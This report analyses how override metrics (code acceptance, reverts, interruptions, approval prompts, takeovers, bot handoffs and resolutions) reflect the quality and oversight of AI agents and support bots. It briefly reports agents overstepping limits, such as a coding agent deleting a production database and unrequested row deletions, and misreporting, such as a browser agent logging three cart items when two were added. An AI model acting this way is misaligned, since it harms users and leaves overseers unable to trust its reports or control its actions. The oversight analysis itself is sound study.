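*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Each standard deviation of additional experience was associated with an acceptance rate for agent code about 6% above the mean in relative terms (53% if the mean were 50%). The pattern reversed for Cursor's inline completions, which junior developers accepted more often.

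Schulz, writing for Cursor, had expected less experienced developers to accept more agent code, and offers three possible explanations for why experienced developers accepted more. They may give the agent better instructions and context, they may choose better-defined tasks, or they may be more confident in their ability to judge the code. In the first two cases, the accepted code is better. In the third, experienced developers accept the same code more often, which is fine if their confidence is justified. The study's acceptance figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so a team whose senior engineers accept the most code shouldn't conclude that they also check the most.

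### Suggestions from AI reviewers

Before code joins a shared project, its author usually opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can comment on, approve or refuse. AI agents now write many of those comments, so an author can override an agent by ignoring its advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Code authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. A suggestion counted as adopted if the line was changed to be closer to the proposed text and the change remained in the merged code.

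To learn why developers didn't adopt some AI suggestions, the researchers labelled 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the agent had probably found a real issue. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or covered something already handled. In 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the issue, but the researchers found no matching change. In 10.2%, the developer preferred another style or implementation. Most of the rest were postponed.

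About 24% of all AI suggestions would be both unadopted and wrong (83.4% unadopted times 28.7% wrong) if the unanswered suggestions resembled the answered ones. They may not, because people may reply mainly when a suggestion is interesting or annoying, and between 85% and 87% of conversations that an AI agent opened ended without a reply. For most of the ignored suggestions, nobody recorded whether they were wrong or whether anyone had read them.

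Adoption isn't a clear sign of quality either. Adopted suggestions from AI agents added an average of 0.24 lines of code to a file, compared with 0.09 for those from people. The AI suggestions also slightly raised measures of the code's complexity, while the human ones slightly lowered them. The differences per suggestion are tiny, but they count against the assumption that any suggestion a developer accepts improves the code.

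### When pull requests double and the rates stay flat

For agent-written code, the merge rate (the share of pull requests that enter the main codebase) serves as an acceptance rate, and the revert rate (the share that undo an earlier pull request) serves as a late override rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found agent-written pull requests merge faster than human ones but are accepted less often.

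Agents' and humans' pull requests are hard to compare because people review them differently. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at projects that merge some pull requests without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructuring and 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human work across types. The projects seem to decide what to review by perceived risk, which is sensible, but it means that agents' merged test changes have had much less checking on average than their merged bug fixes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it probably comes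 from a few prolific people whose work mostly goes unreviewed.

He et al. followed one company through such a change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

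| | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were merged as often as others. A manager who saw only the merge and revert rates would conclude that the company got twice the output at the same quality.

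The merge rate is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%. Total volume also grew 3.1-fold, so the number of unmerged pull requests rose about fivefold. Some of these may be quick experiments that developers dropped themselves, and some may still have been open when the data ended. He and colleagues also point out that a merge rate carries little information about quality once review has become lenient or automated, because pull requests no longer have to pass the same check.

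Reverts are better evidence because they usually happen after something goes wrong in use, which doesn't depend on how carefully a reviewer read the code. But a steady revert rate is still compatible with large changes in review. Suppose 5% of pull requests contain a defect serious enough to revert, reviewers who write comments catch half of these, other reviewers catch none, and the company later notices and reverts 40% of the defects that got through.

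| | Comments on 39% of pull requests | Comments on 21% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective and merged, per 1,000 opened | 40 | 45 |
| Later reverted | 16 | 18 |
| Never noticed | 24 | 27 |
| Never noticed, with volume up 3.1-fold | 24 | 83 |

The revert rate rises from 1.6% to 1.8%, which few people would notice on a chart, while the number of undetected defects more than triples. Most of that increase comes from volume, because tripling output at a constant defect rate puts three times as many bad changes in the codebase. Customers are affected by the number of defects, even when the rate barely changes.

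Growth also lowers the reported revert rate, because the company divides this month's reverts by this month's pull requests, even though the reverted changes were merged earlier. If volume rises steadily by about 9% a month, which gives the 3.1-fold increase, and reverts come three months after the merge, the rate looks about 22% lower than it would at constant volume. In the example, the 1.8% would appear as 1.4%, which would look like a decline. He and colleagues mention this dilution among their reasons for caution.

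Developers may also have shifted from reverting faulty changes to repairing them, because an agent can write a fix in minutes. AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.4 times as many revert pull requests per developer, 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They did find that developers who had just merged an AI-written pull request were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within one or two weeks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses fixes by other developers and problems that surface later.

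Sarkar's study, as Schulz reports it, found a similar result for reverts. After Cursor made its agent the default, companies already using the product merged 39% more pull requests relative to companies that did not use it, with no significant change in the revert rate and slightly fewer bug fixes. Agreement between two studies with different data makes a collapse in quality unlikely. If defects per pull request had tripled and people had noticed them as often as before, reverts would have roughly tripled too, and both studies would have shown it. But both could have missed a slow rise in defects, especially in code that rarely breaks or whose failures nobody traces back to the pull request that caused them.

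## What do approvals, interruptions and takeovers show about agents that work for long stretches?

The user of an agent that works for half an hour on a single request can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and stand ready to stop it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, not only on the model. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database. An interruption rate would have missed that failure, because the founder learned of it only afterwards.

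Each style of supervision produces a different kind of override. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions over 100 turns, and 10 of them are wrong, each in a different turn. The user notices half of the mistakes whichever way she supervises.

| | She approves each action | She lets the agent run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval prompts | 500 | 0 |
| Rejections | 5 (1% of prompts) | No prompts to reject |
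| Interruptions | 0 | 5 (5% of turns) |
| Wrong actions she misses | 5 | 5 |

When she changes style, the interruption rate rises from 0% to 5% and the rejection rate disappears, although the agent makes the same mistakes as before.

### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks this change among people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

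According to Anthropic, new users approve actions one by one and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic attributes only 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing context or corrections, so an interruption doesn't always mean the user was monitoring closely.

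The overall interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approved sessions grew from 20% to 40% of all sessions. For the change of style alone to explain that rise, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with approvals and 21% in auto-approved sessions, assuming that both rates stayed fixed and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. That difference is very large, so other causes probably contribute.

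Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also last longer. If turns lasted twice as long and users stopped the agent equally often per minute of work, a 5% interruption rate per turn would become 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), even if users were no more attentive. Counting interruptions per hour of agent work would remove this effect.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Someone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Comparing such heavy users with everybody who tried the product could produce a rising curve even if no individual changed, so here too it would help to follow the same people over time.

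A rollout rule that treats more interruptions as a reason not to expand an agent's autonomy would work badly here, because it would count against the agent most among the people who use it most and give it the most freedom.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic sees this as part of a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

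This is better evidence than a falling intervention rate alone because measured results also improved, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic used Claude to sort the sessions by difficulty and judge whether they succeeded. The doubling applies only to the hardest of four categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session. The staff also had four months to learn which tasks the agent does well and how to describe them, so both the staff and the agent contributed to the improvement. A company whose employees are new to the agent shouldn't expect the same success with 3.3 interventions per session.

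The two trends are compatible because one is measured per turn and the other per session. Suppose a user splits a job into 40 short turns and interrupts 2 of them. A few months later, she splits a similar job into 10 long turns and interrupts 1. Her interruption rate per turn has doubled from 5% to 10%, but her interruptions per session have halved.

Supervision also decreases as the work gets more complex. Anthropic estimates that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks in its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude labeled the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If fewer people are watching complex work, we should expect fewer overrides on it, whatever its quality.

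Nearly all of the Claude Code evidence comes from software work, which Anthropic calls unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. In fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to let an agent act without approval. If they do so anyway, interruptions will be less informative, because people will notice fewer mistakes while the agent works.

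### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, users rejected 3% of approval prompts and 39% of plans. The company suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex. In an experiment that supports this, testers approved most of the dangerous commands Anthropic had planted. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, also accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

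The number of decisions in a plan could account for the whole gap. A user who rejects each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she gave each step no more attention than she gives a prompt.

Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet and refusing a plan is a natural way to ask for a better one. By the time the agent requests permission to run a command, the user has often agreed to the task behind it, so she has less reason to object even if she reads the command. Plans are probably easier to judge too, because most people can tell whether they want the payment page rewritten, but fewer can tell at a glance whether a long shell command deletes the wrong folder.

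The figures suggest that people express their wishes mostly at the planning stage, and rejected plans may be better evidence than rejected commands of whether an agent understands what users want. But a 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people reject the bad ones. To find out which approval requests people actually read, a team could log how long each one stays on screen before the user answers. It could also plant faulty plans as well as faulty commands to see whether users reject them.

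The 3% also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions skip prompts, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers effectively the same because a script can do anything a command can. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

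People presumably turn off the prompts they would have approved anyway, so the rejection rate would probably have been below 3% if every action had still produced a prompt. Rules that turn off prompts also make the two styles of supervision harder to tell apart, since a session without full auto-approval may still produce few prompts.

The rates changed meaning again in August 2026, when auto mode became the default for many users. In auto mode a classifier checks each action, and manual prompts return only if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The agent may also ask for approval after a block. The requests that still reach a person are therefore the more doubtful ones. For example, if users would have rejected 30 of 1,000 actions, but the classifier decides 960 of them and users reject 12 of the remaining 40, the rejection rate per prompt rises from 3% to 30%. A chart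 that runs through August 2026 would show a sharp rise even if neither the agent nor its users had changed.

Anthropic also compared harm in manually approved sessions and auto mode sessions. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database, which the user had not explicitly asked for, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is more useful than either rejection rate because it includes harm that nobody objected to. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it is if the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

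### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Users can also object after the agent has finished. In the SWE-chat data of Baumann and colleagues, verbal pushback (45.7% of turns) was about ten times as common as interruption (4.5%), so a team that tracks only interruptions would miss most objections.

The interruption rate in SWE-chat is lower than Anthropic's 9% for experienced users, although developers who install a new session-logging tool are unlikely to be beginners. This may be partly because SWE-chat usually lacks sessions whose output the developer abandoned. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions that ended the session early were among the most common problems in the least successful sessions, so the missing sessions probably contain more interruptions than the recorded ones.

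The pushback rate was roughly 46% whether the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, some of it or none, and the interruption rate ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2%. Both rates also stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything more than doubled. People who delegate the coding are evidently still reacting to the results. But they may be reacting only to what they see on the screen, and the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything also introduced the most security findings per line.

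Interruptions are recorded in the session log, so counting them takes little judgement. The pushback figure is much less certain because it relies on yes-or-no labels from the language model, which were wrong on 21% of test prompts. If the same error rate applied to the whole dataset, true pushback would be about 25% if every error were a false alarm and about 67% if every error were a miss. If the model mislabelled pushback and other prompts at the same rate, the formula for correcting an override rate gives 43%.

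The model's instructions make false alarms quite likely. They favour the pushback label in unclear cases when the message contains words such as "undo", "wrong" or "never mind". They also count it as a correction when a user changes the requirements halfway through. The size of the error depends on how users write, so a company that wants to use such a rate should first have people label a few hundred of its own users' messages.

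Pushback also varied by type of work, reaching 74% for prompts about visual interfaces against 46% overall. If a company releases an agent first to its database engineers and then to its designers, the agent may therefore seem to get worse. Comparing pushback rates only within the same type of work would avoid this.

An interruption also requires somebody to be present. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode and receives finished pull requests in the morning. The interruption rate for such work will be close to zero however good or bad the agent is. Any overrides will appear the next day as rejected pull requests, edits or complaints, so a team comparing overnight runs with daytime ones has to count these too.

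### How often the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. These pauses aren't overrides, but they can lower the override rate, because a well-timed question can make an interruption unnecessary.

Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, a smaller share than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the difference between the two studies surprising.

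The most likely reason is that the studies counted different things. Claude Code has a built-in tool that shows the user a question with a set of options, and SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to this tool. If an agent simply ends its reply with "Should I also update the tests?", it makes no such call. Anthropic had Claude read a sample of completed turns and group the reasons for stopping, which can pick up questions in ordinary text. Its categories are also broad:

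| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is a clarification in the narrow sense. The users also differ, since SWE-chat covers open-source developers who publish their sessions, and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The kind of work also has an effect, as agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code and 2.7% of turns that involved explaining or testing it.

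The two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions from their counts. Anthropic presents the pauses as an important form of oversight, while Baumann and colleagues worry that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. Neither count can settle the disagreement, because a question helps only if it comes at the right moment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. A better measure would take the tasks that went wrong because the agent guessed and count how many times it had checked with the user first.

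### Taking over a browser

Agents that operate a web browser allow a third form of override, where the user takes the mouse and does part of the task herself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system with this feature. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the live browser at any time, and they must approve actions that the agent can't reverse.

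Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with an agent: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts. That is 16 wrong results out of 31, although the participants had the controls they needed to correct the agent.

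The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so 16 out of 31 is weak evidence about everyday use. But the result does show that being able to take over doesn't help a person who hasn't noticed a problem. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. This error would not have shown up in a takeover rate.

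Most participants also wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Someone who returns after the agent has finished can only check the result or redo it, and a count of takeovers during the run leaves out that rework. Some takeovers also involve no error, as when an agent is designed to stop and give the user control of the browser so that she can log in to her bank. A useful takeover rate excludes these planned cases and includes tasks that people redo afterwards.

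### Self-driving cars

The longest public record of takeovers comes from self-driving cars in California. For about a decade, companies testing these cars on the state's roads had to report disengagements, which are times when a car left autonomous mode and a test driver took control. People commonly ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Critics objected that the numbers weren't comparable. Companies tested on different roads, and an hour of driving in a busy city centre produces more difficult situations than one on a quiet suburban street. Companies could also give their drivers different instructions. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles each, and the software fails 10 times in each fleet. One company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, which adds 90 precautionary takeovers, while the other company's drivers wait longer and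 add only 10. The first reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second one every 5,000, so the more cautious company looks five times worse.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, came to agree with part of this criticism. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules explains that the old requirement covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, and led companies to overreport events unrelated to safety. Under the new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In the example, each company would report 10.

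The narrower definition removes much of the noise, but it relies more on judgement. If a driver brakes because the car hasn't slowed down for a pedestrian, nobody knows whether the car would have braked half a second later. The old rule counted that takeover regardless. Under the narrower one, the company has to decide whether the system was failing, and it has an interest in the answer. A software team faces the same problem when it drops "cosmetic" edits from its override rate.

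California approved the new rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set out a staged rollout, in which a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy commercially. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that some provisions took effect at once and others are being phased in.

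Once the safety driver leaves the car, nobody is there to take over, so the state can no longer use takeovers as a measure in the second stage. It needs signals that don't depend on a driver's reaction. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* lists vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and system failures among the data that companies must now provide. The exact duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to a legal summary by Inside Global Tech. Coding agents pose the same problem, since a team that switches off approval prompts loses its rejection rate when it most needs to know whether switching them off was a good idea.

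The DMV can also withdraw a permission. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and citing recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

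## What does a handoff rate show about a customer-support bot?

The handoff rate is the share of conversations that a support bot passes to a human. A customer stuck with the bot can ask for a person, come back later or give up, but she can't take over its work as a test driver can take over from a self-driving car. Only asking for a person raises the handoff rate.

Companies often report the opposite of the handoff rate, called containment, which is the share of conversations that involved no human. A related measure, deflection, counts the contacts that a bot or help page keeps away from staff. Higginson writes in *Salesforce Is Putting Deflection-Era Customer Service on Notice* that companies judged service automation by deflection for years, and that this controlled costs but did not consistently solve problems. Resolution is supposed to mean that the bot solved the customer's problem.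 Repeat contact means the same customer comes back about the same problem within a set time.

### Four success rates from the same conversations

Suppose a bot handles 10,000 conversations in a month. It hands 3,000 to staff, customers abandon 1,500, and the bot answers and closes the other 5,500. Of those 5,500 customers, 900 return within a week with the same problem, and 2,500 confirm that the bot solved their problem.

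| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | (10,000 − 3,000) / 10,000 | 70% |
| Containment without abandoned conversations | 5,500 / 10,000 | 55% |
| The same, without customers who returned | 4,600 / 10,000 | 46% |
| Resolution confirmed by the customer | 2,500 / 10,000 | 25% |

The 1,500 customers who gave up count as successes in the containment rate. If the bot became so tiresome that another 500 customers gave up instead of asking for a person, the rate would rise from 70% to 75%.

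Even with all four figures, the share of customers the bot helped is uncertain. If nobody who confirmed a solution came back, 2,100 customers neither confirmed nor returned. Some got their answer and closed the window, and others phoned the company or took their business elsewhere. Some of the 1,500 who abandoned the conversation may also have found what they needed in the bot's first message. The share could therefore be from 25% to 61%. It could also be below 25%, because a customer who thanks the bot for promising a refund doesn't yet know whether the money will arrive.

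The 900 returns are probably an undercount too, because the company may not link a chat on Monday to the same customer's phone call on Thursday.

### What vendors count as a resolution

Several vendors now charge for each resolution, so how they define a resolution determines what a company pays as well as what appears on its dashboard. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, says the definition "varies wildly" across the market. Vendors differ mainly in how they treat a customer who stops replying.

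Fin, the bot made by the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution is either confirmed, when the customer writes something like "that helped", or assumed, when she leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves this way counts as an assumed resolution, and the business using Fin pays for it. If Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person, there is no charge. Fin's maker also deducts the resolution if she later returns to the same conversation, and her silence doesn't count as a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question.

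These rules can count a customer as helped even though she asked for a person. Companies can set Fin to collect information before a handoff, and if the customer asks for a person but never supplies it, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved. An employee who steps in doesn't cancel the resolution either, unless the customer had asked for more help or Fin had no answer. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, bosbeest objected that staff would only write to a customer in the same chat to solve the problem. Intercom's reply corrected an earlier statement by the company and confirmed the rule. If the employee was correcting a wrong answer, the resolution rate leaves out that override.

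If a customer hasn't followed up within 72 hours, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the bot solved the problem. Zendesk calls the conversation a verified resolution if the model judges that it did, and a contained resolution if not. Until May 2026, only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate on the company's dashboard. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate now includes both types, although businesses still pay only for verified ones. A bot with 4,000 verified and 1,500 contained resolutions in 10,000 conversations would go from 40% to 55% without any change in its answers. Zendesk warned businesses about the increase and recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard is consistent, but a team that compares it with last year's slides will see an increase caused by the new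 definition.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rules, as explained by Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at the company. A conversation counts as resolved after two hours of silence in messaging or ten minutes by phone, if it had more than two turns and the customer neither complained nor asked for a person. Asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that only what happens within the conversation counts. Salesforce's launch announcement promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's rules that holds only if the customer says so before leaving.

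The last row of this table shows the results of applying the three sets of rules to the 10,000 conversations above. These results are based on the assumptions that the 1,500 customers who gave up did so silently after an unhelpful answer, and that the 900 who returned reopened the same conversation and asked for a person, 600 of them within 72 hours and 300 later.

| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
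| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When silence counts | When the customer leaves after an answer | After 72 hours | After 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by phone |
| What decides the outcome | What the customer writes after the last answer | A language model that reads the conversation | Fixed rules applied to the session |
| If the customer returns | Reopening the same conversation cancels the resolution | A return within 72 hours prevents it | No effect once the session is over |
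| Resolution rate in the example | 61% | 64% | 70% |

Zendesk's 64% includes contained resolutions, so its billed rate would be lower. Its billing rule is the strictest of the three because a model checks the conversation and doesn't have to count a silent customer as satisfied. But the model checks only the text, which wouldn't show that a refund never arrived. Zendesk (2026) describes the check as independent confirmation, although the model belongs to Zendesk, which earns money when a conversation passes. A company could test the check by phoning a sample of customers whose conversations passed.

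The definitions may change again, because Salesforce (2026) has agreed to buy Fin and expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027. A company that keeps its own record of handoffs, returns and confirmations can still compare one year with the next if the vendor's formula changes.

### How many of the counted resolutions were real?

ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports Fin's claim of a 76% resolution rate across more than 12,000 customers. That figure includes assumed resolutions, where the person stopped replying, so the number of people who got help depends on why they went silent.

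There is little public evidence on what a handoff rate shows about a customer-support bot, and most of it comes from people with a complaint. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, Wright (2026), an Intercom customer, reported that many of her company's conversations that were assumed resolved were not, but gave no count. An escalation rule for inactive customers made matters worse, because Fin, Intercom's bot, then sent everyone to staff without answering even basic questions.

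A commenter on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* reported that about 30 of 100 tickets their company checked were not really resolved. The commenter blamed busy seasons, when staff can take more than 72 hours to reply. At the time, Zendesk counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff had written within 72 hours, so slow staff replies could raise the bot's success rate. Zendesk has since stopped charging for one type of these automatic replies.

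Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports that nearly one in seven interactions that looked successful in the logs had failed the user. This figure is more credible than most vendor numbers because it counts against Salesforce's own interest. It covers AI agents in general, and it came from reading transcripts, so it misses failures that appeared only later.

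If between one in seven and three in ten of Fin's claimed resolutions had failed, its true resolution rate would be 53% to 65% instead of 76%. Neither failure rate was measured on Fin, so this range only shows how much the 76% depends on counting silent customers as resolved.

### Good handoffs and bad ones

A bot can hand over a disputed charge after the first message because an employee has to decide the case, or only after the customer has asked for a person four times. Both count equally in the handoff rate, but the first is good service and the second is closer to a takeover, because the customer had to overrule the bot.

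If 2,700 of the 3,000 handoffs in the example were prompt and 300 came only after the customer insisted, few people would worry about the 30% rate. The rate would be the same if the bot had obstructed 2,700 customers and handed off only 300 promptly. A log could distinguish the two cases by recording how many messages each customer sent between first asking for a person and reaching one.

Some handoffs have little to do with the quality of the bot's answers. Salesforce now counts customers who want a person from the start separately from those whose question the bot couldn't resolve. Handoffs can also happen by mistake. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the bot on the company's own help site at first mistook customers who needed help with their "live chat" for customers asking for a human.

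Intercom charges $0.99 for a handoff built into one of Fin's procedures. Its *Understanding Fin outcomes* argues that a handoff with full context is a valuable result if it is the right one for the business. That is reasonable, but charging for these handoffs means that the number of paid outcomes can grow while staff receive more conversations.

A very low handoff rate can be a problem because some customers need a person no matter how good the bot is. Suppose 10% of customers have a problem only an employee can solve. If the bot hands off 1% of conversations, at least nine in ten of those customers didn't reach an employee through the bot, yet the containment rate counts them as successes.

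Salesforce's help site once had a handoff rate of 1%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, recalled that his team celebrated the figure, then read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a human while the bot kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the rate rose to about 5%. At the site's later volume of 45,000 conversations a week, the difference is about 1,800 conversations a week. Joe Inzerillo, another Salesforce executive, said customer satisfaction rose when the bot and staff worked together, but he gave no figures.

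Slowey also described the 5% rate as a decrease. *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, from the same summer, quotes him as saying that the rate was 26% at launch and that the company had "driven it down to just 5 percent". Both accounts could be true if the rate started at 26%, partly because the bot misread requests, then fell to 1% and rose to 5%. But VentureBeat presents the 1% as the initial rate, and neither article dates the changes. One article therefore uses the 5% as evidence that the bot became more efficient, while the other uses it as evidence that the bot became more considerate.

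### What Salesforce's resolution rates add up to

Salesforce's published resolution rates for the site are also hard to reconcile. VentureBeat reported 84% in mid-2025. A page by Tableau, a Salesforce company, gives both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%". In 2026 Salesforce claimed to have resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. If it resolved 84% of the first million, it must have resolved about 66% of the next 3.3 million.

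The rate may have fallen because the bot got worse, or because it received harder questions as it spread to more products and languages. It may also have fallen because Salesforce began to count resolutions more strictly. Tableau mentions a model that helps the team distinguish true resolutions from deflections.

Case volume can be used to check a bot's resolution rate without relying on anyone's definition of a resolution. After nine months and a million conversations, Salesforce's support cases had fallen by 5%, while site traffic had risen by 2%. A million conversations in nine months is about 26,000 a week, of which the bot resolved about 21,500 at the 84% rate. If each of those had replaced a case, and cases would otherwise have grown with traffic, Salesforce must have been handling about 300,000 cases a week before the bot arrived. The site gets 3 to 4 million visits a month, or around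 800,000 a week, so more than a third of visits would have had to end in a support case, which seems unlikely. Most of the resolved conversations probably replaced a search through help articles, which is useful to the customer but saves little staff time.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. It said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The drop in repeat inquiries is the most relevant claim, because a bot that ends chats without solving the problem should produce more of them, although they also fall when customers stop expecting an answer.

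In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality. Klarna started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the bot, and later that year it reported that the bot was doing the work of about 850 human agents.

These statements don't contradict each other. Suppose that 90% of chats are simple, and that satisfaction with them rises from 80 to 82 out of 100 when the bot takes over, while satisfaction with the other 10% falls from 80 to 62. The average is still 80, so the company can truthfully report that satisfaction hasn't changed, even though one customer in ten gets much worse service. Klarna hasn't published the figures that would show whether this happened, and it is the only source for both its original success and its later regret.

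Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment hadn't adequately considered all relevant business factors.

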